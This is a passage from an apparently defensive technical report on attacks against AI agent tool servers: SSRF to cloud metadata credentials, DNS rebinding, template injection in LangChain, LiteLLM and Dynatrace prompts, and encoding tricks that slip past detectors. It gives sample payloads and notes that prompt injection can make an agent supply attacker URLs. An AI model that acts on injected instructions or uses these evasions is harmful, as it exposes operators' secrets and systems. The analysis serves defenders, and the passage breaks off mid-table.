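A forged request is dangerous because the tool server sends it, and a server inside a company network can often reach databases and administration pages that a firewall hides from outsiders.

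The standard example is `169.254.169.254`. On Amazon's cloud and several others, a virtual machine can request metadata about itself from this address. The reply can include temporary credentials for the cloud role its operator assigned to it. The address works only from the machine itself, so an attacker elsewhere can't request the credentials directly. But if a tool on that machine fetches and returns them, the attacker can use them until they expire. On a developer's laptop, there is usually nothing at this address.

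OSV lists this theft as a possible result of the Atlassian flaw, but its test only contacts a listener that the tester runs. The server also added `/rest/api/2/myself` to the address it received, and the metadata service has no such page, so an attacker would have needed another step, such as a redirect from their own server.

The evidence is stronger for MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool that converts documents to Markdown. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* explains that the tool's MCP server accepted any address, including the metadata address. According to OpenClawAI, researchers at the security company BlueRock used the server to retrieve credentials on an Amazon virtual machine. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* quotes Microsoft's reply that a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way outside its intended design. This defence is weak when an agent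 operates the tool, because a prompt injection can supply the URL without the user's knowledge.

Amazon's newer metadata service, IMDSv2, requires a token that the client gets with a PUT request. A tool that can only send GET requests, the kind used to fetch web pages, can't get one. An operator can require IMDSv2 without changing the tool.

### From a forged request to running code

Pluto Security combined the header flaw with CVE-2026-27825, a severity 9.1 flaw in which the `confluence_download_attachment` tool saved an attachment to whatever path the caller put in `download_path`. To exploit CVE-2026-27825 alone, an attacker needed a suitable attachment on a Confluence site that the server used. With the header flaw, the attacker could instead direct the server to a fake Confluence site that supplied the file.

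In Pluto Security's attack, the attacker first calls the upload tool with the path of a private key, and the server sends the key to the fake site. The attacker then calls the download tool with `~/.bashrc` as the path, and the commands in the downloaded file run the next time someone opens Bash. Debian's *CVE-2026-27825* describes a version that doesn't need a user to open a shell, because it writes to `/etc/cron.d`, a folder of scheduled jobs. Writing there normally requires administrator rights. Pluto Security says in its summary that the attacker can run code as root, the Unix administrator account, but this applies only if the server runs as root, as servers in containers often do.

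A rule on path arguments could have stopped both tool calls, although it would not have caught the forged destination.

OSV also warns that the attacker's site could return text with instructions for the model. In the code it reproduces, though, the server keeps the chosen destination only for the current request, so an agent would receive that text only if its own requests carried the attacker's header.

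Version 0.17.0 fixed the file-writing flaw by checking that the resolved path is inside a permitted folder. In the published code, that folder defaults to the server's working directory. An operator who relies on the default shouldn't start the server from a home folder, because the check would then allow writes to `.bashrc`. In July, a separate advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-wm45-qh3g-v83f* (2026), covered the upload tools.

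For the header flaw, the same release added checks on the URL's scheme, the address its host name resolves to, and any redirects. It also added an optional list of permitted domains.

### Why matching the text of an address fails

The simplest rules look for particular addresses in text. MCP Tool Shop's *Security Checks* documents Tool-Scan, which inspects tool definitions before anyone uses the tools. Among its examples, `http://127.0.0.1`, the machine's own address, is rated medium severity, and `http://169.254.169.254` is rated critical.

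A rule that matches only such strings can't work reliably on tool calls, because one address can be written in several ways. An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, usually written as four numbers separated by dots. `127.0.0.1` is also `2130706433`, and many URL parsers accept that form. IPv6 has its own address for the same machine, `::1`.

Even a complete list of spellings would miss host names. The owner of a domain can point it to `127.0.0.1`, and the URL then contains an ordinary name. Only a domain name system (DNS) lookup reveals the address, and Tool-Scan can't do one because it makes no network calls.

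The table compares a text match with a test of the address that a name resolves to:

| URL | Match on the two strings | Test of the resolved address |
|---|---|---|
| `http://127.0.0.1:8080/admin` | refuses | refuses |
| `http://2130706433:8080/admin` | allows | refuses |
| `http://news.example/`, which resolves to `127.0.0.1` | allows | refuses |
| `https://example.com/search?q=http://127.0.0.1`, harmless | refuses | allows |
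| `http://wiki.example/`, a company wiki at `10.0.4.12`, harmless | allows | refuses |

The text match also flags text that nobody will fetch, such as a README file in which an agent tells developers to open `http://127.0.0.1:8080`.

MCP Security Standard's *MCP-NET-01* goes further and requires servers either to use an allowlist or to block local, private and metadata addresses. It lists whole private ranges such as `10.0.0.0/8` (every address beginning with 10). But it lists only `127.0.0.1` from the range beginning with 127, all of which is reserved for the local machine, and it has no IPv6 entries. It suggests testing with a request for the metadata address, but a filter that only matches text would pass that test.

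### Testing the address before connecting

A tool server can apply the test in this order:

```text
url = parse(argument)                    # the client's own parser

repeat up to 5 times:
    if url.scheme is not http or https: refuse
    addresses = resolve(url.host)
    if any address is not public: refuse
    reply = fetch(url, connect_to = addresses[0])
    if reply is not a redirect: return reply
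    url = join(url, reply.location)

refuse
```

The check should use the same parser as the client that makes the request, because two parsers can find different hosts in one URL. In `http://example.com@127.0.0.1/`, the part before the `@` is a user name and the host is `127.0.0.1`. A pattern that takes the first name after the slashes would approve `example.com`. The parser also decodes the host where necessary, so the rule doesn't need to.

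The code should then test the host as a number. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* describes a server whose parser rewrote a local address in hexadecimal. The check covered only the dotted form, so it did not catch the rewritten address. A standard IP address library avoids this mistake by converting both forms to the same number.

The scheme is the part of the URL before the colon. MarkItDown's server accepted `file://` addresses as well as web addresses, so it could read files on its own machine without making a network request. A tool for web pages needs only the `http` and `https` schemes.

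A hostname can resolve to several addresses, and the client may use any of them, so all must pass the check. The Atlassian fix uses Python's `is_global`, which is true only for public addresses and is safer than a list of forbidden ranges. The MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers, instead used Go's standard functions and one extra range to recognise private addresses. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44430*, this missed some reserved IPv6 ranges, including two kinds of address that contain an IPv4 address. Version 1.7.7 fixed the flaw.

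Blocking NAT64 addresses, one of those two kinds, can cause false alarms. On some IPv6-only networks, every website that has only an IPv4 address appears under a NAT64 address, so rejecting the whole range would block much of the web. A rule can avoid this by extracting the IPv4 address and testing that instead.

Developers can use the URL checks in FastMCP, LangChain and Pydantic AI, three toolkits for building agents and their tools, instead of writing their own. Homemade checks are easy to get wrong. For example, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reported a request forgery flaw, with a severity of 9.2, in the functions that `mcp-fetch-server` used to check URLs and resolved addresses.

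### DNS rebinding and redirects

The first Atlassian fix resolved the name in the header, tested the address and then discarded it. When the server later made its request, it looked up the name again. In a DNS rebinding attack, the owner of a domain answers the first lookup with a public address and the second with an internal one. The public address passes the test, and the server then connects to the internal address. A file tool has the same problem if someone changes a link after the tool checks the path but before it opens the file.

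OSV's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) reported the gap in July, and version 0.22.0 closed it. According to the advisory, the published test simulates both lookups and doesn't attack a running server. A real attacker would have to control a domain's DNS server and change its answer in the short time between the check and the connection. The gap has a severity score of 6.5, lower than the original flaw's 8.2.

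The remedy is to connect to the address that passed the test. If a developer replaces the name in an HTTPS URL with this address, the client will normally reject the connection, because the site's certificate is issued for the name. OSV suggests a custom resolver that gives the client the tested address while the URL keeps its name. FastMCP returns the resolved addresses with the validated URL, so the connecting code can use them. If the server reaches the web through a proxy, the proxy usually does the lookup, so the test has to run there.

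Each redirect needs the same treatment, since a harmless public site can redirect the client to an internal address. Bishop Fox reports a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-41297, in the plugin downloader of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The Atlassian fix also checks redirects, but the published code passes the new location to the URL check unchanged. Sites often redirect to a bare path such as `/login`, which the check would probably refuse because it has no scheme. Joining the path to the current URL first, as in the pseudocode, prevents this false alarm.

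### Harmless requests to private addresses

A coding agent that changes a website often starts a development server and opens `http://localhost:3000` to see the result. The address test blocks this request. LangChain's *validate_safe_url* has an `allow_private` option for such cases, but it permits private addresses and the local machine, which is more than the agent needs. A developer could instead permit only port 3000 on the local machine, which would still keep the agent from reaching a database on another port.

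Internal wikis cause the same problem for office agents. The company wiki in the table has a private address, so the test refuses every page on it, and an agent cannot use it to answer staff questions. The operator can permit the wiki by name. In the Atlassian server, permitted domains apparently skip the address test, an exemption that a company with Jira on its own network would need. However, anyone who gains control of a permitted domain's DNS record can direct the server to any internal address.

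Some fetch tools are meant to open any page the user mentions, so their operators can't list the destinations in advance. The test for public addresses is then the only practical rule on the URL. It blocks few legitimate requests if the agent works only with the public web, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection from getting the agent to send a secret to an attacker's public site in the URL. Running the tool in an agent without access to secrets prevents this.

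### Destination allowlists and network controls

An allowlist of destinations suits tools that need only a few sites, such as Microsoft's MCP server for its Learn documentation. Tenable's *TRA-2025-36* reports that an attacker without an account could make the server send arbitrary HTTP requests. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

The allowlist entries have to be narrow. Anyone can open a site under `atlassian.net`, so a list that accepts every name ending in that domain would let an attacker receive stolen files on their own Confluence site. An entry for the company's own site, such as `ourcompany.atlassian.net`, avoids this, but someone has to add each new site before the agent can use it.

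An operator can run the tool in a container that has no route to internal services, as Bishop Fox recommends, and block connections to `169.254.169.254`. These network controls act on the connection itself, so they work regardless of how an attacker spells the URL, what the second DNS lookup returns, or where a redirect leads. They also work when the destination comes from a header, as in the Atlassian server, where a rule on tool arguments wouldn't catch it.

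A network control is less precise than a rule in the tool, because it usually applies to every request the program makes. Blocking the metadata address breaks a tool server that needs cloud credentials to read its own storage. If the wiki and the payroll system share an address, a firewall that filters by address can't allow one and block the other. Requests that a machine sends to itself don't reach a firewall elsewhere on the network. In a container, `127.0.0.1` normally refers to the container, so a forged local request can reach only services inside it.

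If a tool can fetch any public page, the operator can keep the address test in the tool and also run the tool in a container that can't reach the internal network. If the agent also needs the wiki, the operator can give it a second tool that reaches only the wiki.

### Where the 36.7% figure comes from

Articles on MCP security often claim that 36.7% of servers are vulnerable to SSRF. The figure comes from BlueRock, which scanned more than 7,000 public servers. SkillsIndex attributes it to the research behind BlueRock's *MCP Trust Registry*, a free service that rates servers. SkillsIndex says the servers "are vulnerable", while OpenClawAI calls them "potentially vulnerable".

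The second wording fits better, because a registry result lists the rules a server triggered, and Petri says many of the servers shared "unbounded network fetch behavior". The 36.7% therefore most likely counts servers with a tool that fetches addresses without visible limits. That count can include tools meant to open any page and servers on laptops with no metadata service to attack. These accounts describe an actual theft of credentials only for MarkItDown.

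Studies that checked for working attacks found much lower numbers. The seven SSRF bugs that Ananto and colleagues confirmed affect at most 2.6% of the servers they ran, though many other servers had dropped out of the test. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, examined more than 19,000 repositories and report that 4.1% of the flaws an AI system identified were exploitable. That percentage covers every type of flaw, so it can't be used to correct BlueRock's figure. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a study in which other scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky and the researchers judged those signals unreliable.

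*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account that these organisations and the database company Weaviate all fixed an SSRF flaw in their MCP servers. A defender can check a server by hosting a harmless web page on an internal test machine and using the server's fetch tool to open it. If the request appears in the test machine's log, the tool can reach that part of the network.

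## Server-side template injection: prompt templates that evaluate their input

Template engines fill gaps in a prepared text. Websites have long used them to build pages. Agent frameworks use them mainly for prompts, because the same instructions go to the model many times with a different question or document inserted. In Jinja2, a widely used engine for Python, double braces mark a gap, and the text between them is an expression, which can be a variable name, a calculation or a function call.

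A developer can put a customer's text into a letter in two ways:

```python
name = "{{ 7*7 }}"

Template("Dear {{ name }}").render(name=name)   # Dear {{ 7*7 }}
Template("Dear " + name).render()               # Dear 49
```

In the first line, Jinja2 inserts the text unchanged. In the second, the text is already part of the template when Jinja2 reads it, so Jinja2 evaluates the expression. A customer called Anna gets the same letter either way, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the mistake.

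### Attribute access in LangChain's prompt templates

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026) describes CVE-2025-65106, a flaw in LangChain's prompt templates. The flaw affects applications that accept whole templates from untrusted users, for example by letting each customer write their own prompt. Applications that accept only values for a fixed template are not affected.

F-string, one of LangChain's three template formats, uses Python's formatting syntax with single braces, as in `{question}`. A template can also use a dot to read a value's attributes. For example, `{msg.__class__.__name__}` prints the name of `msg`'s type, which is harmless. But Python functions have an internal attribute, `__globals__`, that gives access to the variables of the surrounding program. From there an attacker may reach the environment variables, where servers often keep API keys. The syntax can't call functions,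 so attackers can mainly use it to read secrets.

LangChain used Python's parser to list the variables in a template. For `{msg.__class__} and {x}`, the parser returns `msg.__class__` and `x`. LangChain accepted both as variable names without checking that they were plain names, and Python's formatter later looked up the `__class__` attribute on `msg`.

The demonstrated f-string attack is harder to carry out than the description suggests, because the caller must also supply a dummy value named `msg.__class__.__name__`. An attacker who controls only the template may be unable to do that. The demonstration for Mustache, another of the formats, needs no dummy value, yet OSV treats f-string as the clear vulnerability and the Mustache change as extra hardening.

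The damage also depends on what the application passes to the template. If the values are plain strings, an attacker can find little in them. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-65106* rates the flaw Important because attackers can move through Python's internal objects. LangChain's later advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026), is more reserved, noting that applications with user-written templates often expose only simple values to them.

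GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) lists versions 0.3.80 and 1.0.7 as the first fixes. They required every variable name in an f-string template to be a plain Python name. The later advisory, from April 2026, showed that this check was incomplete. Two template classes, for dictionaries and images, didn't apply it. It also overlooked a second pair of braces inside a format specifier, the part after a colon that sets things like the number of decimals. Versions 0.3.84 and 1.2.28 closed both gaps. A tool server that accepts such templates could apply much the same check itself:

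```python
for _, name, spec, _ in Formatter().parse(template):
    if name is not None and not name.isidentifier():
        refuse()
    if spec and ("{" in spec or "}" in spec):
        refuse()
```

The check allows `{value:.2f}`, which prints a number with two decimals, because the parser separates the name from the format specifier. A text pattern that refused any dot between braces would block it. The check refuses `{value:{width}}`, a legitimate way to set a column's width from a second variable, so a developer who uses it has to write the width as a number instead.

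### LiteLLM and the flaws that only look similar

LiteLLM, a proxy that passes requests to many companies' language models, had a more serious flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42203* (2026), its page for testing prompts rendered users' templates without a sandbox to limit what expressions could reach. A crafted template could therefore run any code inside the proxy, which may hold the operator's API keys for every model provider. The flaw, which has a severity score of 8.6, affected versions from 1.80.5 until the fix in 1.83.7.

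LiteLLM's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-XQMJ-J6MV-4862* (2026), states that an attacker needed a valid proxy key. Averlon's *CVE-2026-37004* covers the same page under another number, but claims that no login was needed and gives a severity score of 9.8. Operators who can't determine which account applies to their installation should assume that no login is needed.

LiteLLM's developers had fixed this mistake before. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-387* (2026) describes an older flaw in which the proxy rendered a chat template from a model's configuration file, and Miggo's *CVE-2024-2952* reports that the fix switched to a sandboxed version of Jinja2. The newer prompt-testing page also rendered templates, but without the sandbox.

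In Giskard Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a developer could introduce the flaw without knowing that a template was involved. OSV's *GHSA-frv4-x25r-588m* (2026) explains that the toolkit's `chat(message)` method treated the message as a Jinja2 template. A developer would expect to pass a user's message to a method with that name, and doing so let the user run code.

Two other well-known flaws from 2026 involve search filters rather than templates, so a rule that looks for template braces is unsuited to detecting them. Spring AI and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel both include a store that finds documents by similarity of meaning and uses a filter to narrow the results. In each, an attacker who controlled part of the filter could run code. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the Semantic Kernel flaw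 a score of 10 and classes it as code injection. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) attributes the Spring AI flaw to Spring's expression language. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to the Semantic Kernel fix, which blocks dangerous attribute names in filters.

### When another program renders the argument later

The LangChain and LiteLLM flaws don't require a tool call. A flaw in the MCP server of Dynatrace, a monitoring service, does. The server's `create_workflow_for_notification` tool sets up an automatic Slack message for when something breaks. CIRCL's *CWE-1336* reproduces the code, shortened here:

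```js
channel: `{{ "${channel}" }}`,
message: `Alert for Team ${teamName}
          Problem ID: {{ event()["display_id"] }}`
```

Two programs fill in this text at different times. During the tool call, JavaScript replaces `${teamName}` with the argument, and the server stores the result in Dynatrace. When a problem occurs, perhaps weeks later, Dynatrace's workflow engine evaluates everything in double braces as Jinja2. If the team name was `{{ event() }}`, the engine replaces it with the full record of the problem and sends the record to the channel.

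The finder tested this on a real Dynatrace account. The approval prompt displayed `{{ event() }}` as the team's name, with no hint that it was an expression, and the operator approved it. The finder then triggered the workflow by hand, and the log showed the message with the event's details filled in. The message never reached Slack because the server's code contained a placeholder instead of a real Slack connection. GitLab's *GHSA-xrmj-5g4g-8987* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 4.2 and lists version 2.0.0 as the fix. Upgrading doesn't remove existing workflows, so an operator should also search them for unintended expressions.

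A gateway inspecting this call would detect only a string named `teamName`. Nothing in the schema or the argument indicates that another company's program will render the string, so the operator has to find that out and attach a rule to the parameter.

A rule that rejects double braces would cause few false positives on `teamName`, since real team names don't contain them. The rule wouldn't be enough for `channel`, because the server places that argument in a quoted string inside an expression that is already open. An attacker can end the string with a quotation mark and doesn't need braces. An allowlist of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, with an optional `#` in front, covers most channel names. If it allows only the letters A to Z, though, it will reject Japanese channel names, which Slack permits.

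The delay can also move the damage to another machine. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85654* (2026) disclosed a template flaw in Amazon's MCP server for its DynamoDB database. The server generates code that sets up tables, and a crafted table, index or attribute name could run commands on whichever computer later deployed that code. An allowlist works for table and index names, because DynamoDB limits them to a few kinds of character, but attribute names can contain almost anything, so the generator has to escape them.

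### Three patterns and the files they flag

Rules for template injection can look for the delimiters, for certain expressions between them, or for internal attributes. Simple versions look like this:

```text
\{\{               double braces
\{\{[^}]*[*(]      a multiplication or function call after them
\.__\w+__          an internal attribute such as .__class__
```

The table shows how they apply to the examples above and to lines a coding agent might routinely write. Helm installs applications on server clusters, Ansible configures servers, GitHub Actions builds and tests code, and React is a library for web pages.

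| Text in an argument | Double braces | Multiplication or call | Internal attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{{7*7}}`, a test for the flaw | flags | flags | allows |
| `{{ event() }}`, Dynatrace | flags | flags | allows |
| `{msg.__class__.__name__}`, LangChain | allows | allows | flags |
| `{message.additional_kwargs[secret]}`, LangChain | allows | allows | allows |
| `{{ .Values.image.tag }}`, harmless, Helm | flags | allows | allows |
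| `{{ worker_count * 2 }}`, harmless, Ansible | flags | flags | allows |
| `${{ hashFiles('package-lock.json') }}`, harmless, GitHub Actions | flags | flags | allows |
| `<div style={{ width: 80 }}>`, harmless, React | flags | allows | allows |
| `self.__class__.__name__`, harmless, Python | allows | allows | flags |

The double-brace rule flags four of the five harmless lines. In the React line, the outer braces mark JavaScript and the inner braces mark an object, so neither pair belongs to a template. The rule that looks for calculations and calls doesn't flag the Helm and React lines, but it still flags the other two, because legitimate templates also contain calculations and calls. The internal-attribute rule is the narrowest of the three. It flags Python code that prints an object's type, which is common in log messages, and it misses the second LangChain example, where the secret is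 in an ordinary attribute.

Double braces can even mean that nothing will be evaluated. In LangChain's f-string format, a developer doubles a brace to print a single one, so a prompt containing sample JSON includes text like `{{"city": "Oslo"}}`. The double-brace rule flags this prompt but misses the single-brace attack.

All of these false alarms occur in files or prompts, where template syntax is expected. The rules should therefore apply to data parameters that feed a template, not to the content parameter of a file-writing tool. Adding the double-brace pattern to a scanner like AEGIS, which searches every string in a call, would stop a coding agent each time it edited a Helm chart.

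Neither AEGIS nor MCP-Guard covers template injection. Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of more than 400 rules, might, but the evidence is indirect. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* mentions that some rules refer to CVEs in LiteLLM, Semantic Kernel and Spring AI. The Semantic Kernel and Spring AI flaws described above weren't template injection, and a rule that refers to a LiteLLM CVE doesn't necessarily match template syntax.

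### Fixed templates, simpler engines and sandboxes

The most reliable remedy is a fixed template that receives untrusted text only as a value. A user can then paste an entire Helm chart into a question and the engine will insert it unchanged, so the tool needs no rule on braces. If a later program renders the result again, as at Dynatrace, this is not enough, and the tool has to escape the value for that second engine. Many chatbots can avoid the problem by building their messages directly, without templates, which LangChain's developers say is often possible.

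When a product needs templates that users can edit, an engine that only replaces names with values is safest. These templates can't do calculations or call functions, so the developer has to prepare values such as totals in advance. LangChain's f-string format now comes close to this design. Its Mustache format can still read values inside dictionaries and lists, but it can no longer read attributes of other objects.

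A test with `{{7*7}}` won't show whether an engine like Mustache is safe. Mustache doesn't do arithmetic, so it looks for a variable named `7*7` and normally prints nothing. LangChain's Mustache templates would have passed this test while exposing attributes.

If users need full expressions, a developer can turn on the engine's sandbox. Jinja2's standard sandbox blocks internal attributes such as `__class__` but allows other attributes and methods. LangChain's developers tightened the sandbox to block all attribute access, including `{{msg.content}}`, the text of a message. This broke existing templates, so version 1.1.3 restored the old behaviour. The developers now advise using Jinja2 only for templates from trusted sources.

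A sandbox also doesn't prevent misuse of functions that an application deliberately provides. `event()` was a normal part of Dynatrace's workflows, so blocking Python's internals wouldn't have stopped the leak. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a similar case in ERPNext, a business management program, where someone allowed to edit contract templates could extract database information from within a restricted environment. Sandboxes can also have flaws themselves. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one in JetBrains YouTrack, a project tracker, that let a highly privileged user run code.

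Developers also forget to turn the sandbox on. Kodem's *GHSA-VWF3-4XXJ-QG6H* reports that ContextForge, an MCP gateway, rendered users' prompt templates with plain Jinja2 until version 1.0.0, so the gateway could run an attacker's code. Rendering templates in a separate process, with no API keys and no network access, limits what an attacker gains if the sandbox fails or was never on.

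## Encoded payloads: decoding before matching in the Core Rule Set and ClawGuard

A rule that tests text works only if it tests the same text that the interpreter reads, and encoding can make the two differ. Percent-encoding, which is used in web addresses, writes a character as `%` followed by its number in hexadecimal, so `h` can also appear as `%68`. Cloudflare's *How URL normalization works* gives the example of a rule that blocks `www.example.com/hello` but not `www.example.com/%68ello`. A web server normally decodes the second address before it looks for the page, so both addresses lead to the same place, but the rule tests the address before it is decoded.

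### One path at three stages of decoding

The percent sign has a code of its own, `%25`, so someone can encode a text twice. The textbook example is `../`. Suppose three detectors all look for these characters but test the argument at different stages:

| Stage | Text | Detector that tests here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sent | `%252e%252e%252f` | plain rule, no decoding | no match |
| After one decoding | `%2e%2e%2f` | rule that decodes once | no match |
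| After two decodings | `../` | rule that decodes until nothing changes | match |

Whether the match is correct depends on how many times the tool decodes its input. Some tools decode twice, for example because a web framework decodes a request's URL and the developer's code decodes it again. Such a tool would go up a folder, so the plain rule and the rule that decodes once would both miss an attack. A tool that decodes once would look for a file with `%2e%2e%2f` in its name and probably find nothing. In that case, the rule that keeps decoding raises a false alarm.

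Many tools don't decode percent-encoding, because ordinary file functions take a path literally. But tool calls travel as JSON, which has its own escapes, such as `\u002e` for a dot, and the JSON parser decodes these before the tool runs. A gateway would miss the escaped dot if it searched the raw message instead of parsing it first. AWS documents that its web firewall extracts the values from JSON before transforming them.

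### How the Core Rule Set prepares its input

The Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of detection rules for web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites. According to OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation*, the rules run on ModSecurity, an open-source firewall engine, and on compatible engines.

The OWASP CRS guide *Making Rules*, which the project is rewriting, divides a rule into four parts: where to look, what to test for, what to do on a match, and which transformations to apply before the test. The about 35 available transformations include decoding percent-encoded text, Base64 and hexadecimal, converting text to lower case, replacing comments and reducing white space.

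The guide shows why one transformation tends to lead to another. Its sample rule looks for `<script>`, the tag that starts program code in a web page. An attacker can write `<sCript>` instead, so the guide adds lowercasing. Browsers also accept a space before the closing bracket, so the guide removes white space. Finally, it decodes HTML entities, which write `<` as `&lt;`. The guide notes that the list of transformations can keep growing and recommends allowlists where possible.

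The order of the steps matters too, because each works on the result of the one before. The sample rule decodes entities last, so a capital S written as an entity appears only after the lowercasing step, and the rule misses it. An older CRS rule for SQL injection, reproduced by LevelBlue, a security company, decodes first. It looks for `union` followed by `select` within about 100 characters:

| Transformation | Result |
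|---|---|
| none yet | `1%20UNION%2F**%2FSELECT%20name` |
| decode percent signs | `1 UNION/**/SELECT name` |
| decode HTML entities | no change |
| convert to lower case | `1 union/**/select name` |
| replace comments with a space | `1 union select name` |
| reduce white space | no change |

The pattern would match this text without the comment step, but a longer comment could push the two words too far apart.

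The same rule also matches a support ticket that says "The credit union asked us to select a new plan". Lowercasing adds more false alarms, such as a ticket titled "Credit Union: Select Plan".

ModSecurity 1 applied a fixed series of transformations to all input. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity 2* criticises that design because the right transformation depends on how the application will use the data. In version 2, rule authors choose the transformations. LevelBlue recommends starting each list with `t:none`, which clears any inherited transformations.

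Packt's *Transformation functions* explains that ModSecurity transforms a copy of the data, and the application still receives the original. This keeps legitimate data intact, but the rule's author has to predict what the application will do with it. A tool server doesn't have to predict this if it decodes the argument once and uses the decoded value for both the test and the operation.

### Decoding too little and too much

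A detector should therefore decode an argument using the same steps, in the same order, as the receiving tool, and then test the result. CRS has had flaws from skipping such steps. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure file upload In modsecurity-crs* describes upload rules that didn't remove white space before checking a file name's extension, so a name with an extra space could pass. Versions 3.3.9 and 4.25.0 fix this.

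Another flaw involved character sets, which determine how bytes become letters. In UTF-7, an obsolete set, `<` becomes `+ADw-`, which a rule for `<` doesn't match. A file-upload request can have several parts, each labelled with its own character set, and CRS accepts only four sets. OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876 critical multipart charset bypass fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8* (2026) reports that the rule enforcing this limit checked only the last part, because the engine stored every label in the same variable and overwrote the previous one before the check ran. The fixed versions store the labels separately and check them all.

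A scanner that loops over a tool call's arguments could contain the same mistake. A developer can test for it by putting a bad value first and a good one last. The allowlist also blocks harmless uploads because it excludes Shift-JIS, a character set that some older Japanese business software still uses.

Decoding too much can turn harmless text into an apparent attack. hawkeyetw's *t:urlDecodeUni*, from the documentation of an engine that uses the same transformations, describes a function that decodes a Microsoft notation in which a character is written as `%u` and four hexadecimal digits. The function converts the wide forms of Latin letters used in East Asian text to ordinary ones. For other characters, it keeps only the last two digits. This turns the Japanese name of Osaka, `%u5927%u962A`, into `'*`, so a rule that looks for apostrophes would flag a customer's address containing that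 name.

Decoding can also cause problems with URLs. GitLab's API identifies a project by a name such as `team%2Fapp`, where `%2F` keeps the slash from dividing the path. If a gateway decodes the name before checking it against an allowlist that expects a single path segment there, the gateway will reject a valid request. Decoding backslash escapes damages Windows paths such as `C:\new\table`, because `\n` and `\t` become a line break and a tab.

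A transformation can also remove information that a rule relies on. ModSecurity has one for command lines, `t:cmdLine`, which deletes the quotation marks and backslashes that can split a program's name. Debian's *REQUEST-932-APPLICATION-ATTACK-RCE.conf*, a copy of the CRS rules for command injection, explains why the rule for Unix commands doesn't use it. The transformation replaces semicolons, which the rule uses to find the start of a command, and converts everything to lower case. The rule instead allows for quotation marks and backslashes between all the letters of each program name. The resulting pattern is so long that it is split into two rules to stay under an 8 KB limit on configuration lines in an old version of the Apache web server.

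The Unix rule matches a program name that follows a character that can start a command. It matches a pet shop search for `dog & cat food` because `cat` is also a program that prints files. The rule is case-sensitive to reduce such false alarms, so `Dog & Cat Food` passes. If the text were lowercased first, that search would match too.

ModSecurity's `multiMatch` option tests the text before and after each transformation, which helps when a transformation might remove evidence of an attack. It takes more processing time and makes false positives more likely.

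### Repeated decoding and its limits

If a gateway doesn't know how often a tool decodes, it can keep decoding until the text stops changing. Mathematicians call such a result a fixed point. For percent-encoding, the procedure looks like this:

```text
text = argument
if length(text) > size_limit: send to a person

repeat up to 5 times:
    decoded = percent_decode(text)
    if decoded == text: return test(text)
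    text = decoded

send to a person
```

Without the limit of five, the loop would still end, because every successful decoding shortens the text, but it could take a very long time. Each layer of encoding adds only two characters, so an argument with a million characters can hold about half a million layers. If the detector reads the whole text on every pass, it reads about 250 billion characters in total. An attacker could keep the gateway busy with a few such calls. Compressed data also needs a limit on output size, since a small file can expand enormously.

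Five decoding passes are plenty for ordinary use. For example, a login page's address may contain the address of the page to open afterwards, which contains an encoded search term, making two layers of encoding. Decoding both layers at once can still cause a false alarm, because the ampersand in a search for `dog&cat food` then looks like part of the outer address.

A detector that reaches a limit should not treat the argument as safe. AEGIS marks such a call as suspicious. Atomicorp's *WAF Rule ID 340362* goes further and rejects requests with the header `Content-Encoding: Identity` on the grounds that the firewall can't decode them. In HTTP, though, "identity" means the sender applied no encoding, so the rule would also block a client that labels plain text this way.

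The fixed-point method doesn't work for Base64, which writes any data with 64 letters, digits and symbols. Base64 has no marker like the percent sign in percent-encoding, so it often looks like ordinary text. For example, the word `test` is valid Base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. A detector should therefore decode Base64 only where it knows the tool will decode it.

### ClawGuard's normaliser

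In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose sending suspicious encodings to a person instead. ClawGuard, published in April 2026, is a security layer for the OpenClaw agent that compares every tool call with lists of forbidden and permitted commands, file paths and network addresses. Some rules are fixed. The agent's language model proposes others from the user's request before the first tool call, and the user confirms them. A call that matches neither the forbidden nor the permitted lists waits for the user's decision.

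The fixed rules take precedence, so they can block work the user has approved. In the paper's worked example, the user asks for a summary of posts on pastebin.com and confirms a rule that permits the site. But the published default rules forbid pastebin.com, so by the paper's logic ClawGuard should have refused the request.

ClawGuard first runs shell commands through an obfuscation normaliser. It looks for hexadecimal, octal and Unicode escapes, Base64 combined with a pipe, `$(...)`, `eval` (which runs text as a command), unusual mixtures of quotation marks, and `${IFS}` in place of spaces. It combines these signs into a weighted score, and ClawGuard sends commands with a medium or high score to the user. Zhao and colleagues don't publish the weights. The paper's main text describes a stricter rule than the appendix, in which any input with these signs counts as ambiguous. A separate default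 rule blocks some disguised commands outright, including Base64 text that the shell would decode and pass to `eval`.

The normaliser then simplifies the command for the other rules by removing quotation marks and some backslashes and replacing a few variables with their usual values. The appendix describes no step that decodes Base64 or hexadecimal text, and percent-encoding isn't among the signs. Omitting percent-encoding is reasonable for shell commands because Bash doesn't decode it, but paths and web addresses need separate treatment.

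Removing quotation marks can change what a command appears to do. Without them, the vertical bar in `grep -E "error|warning" app.log` becomes a pipe, and a rule that splits commands at pipes would find a second program called `warning`.

Several of the signs also occur in routine work:

| Harmless command | Sign |
|---|---|
| `git checkout -b fix-$(date +%F)` | command substitution |
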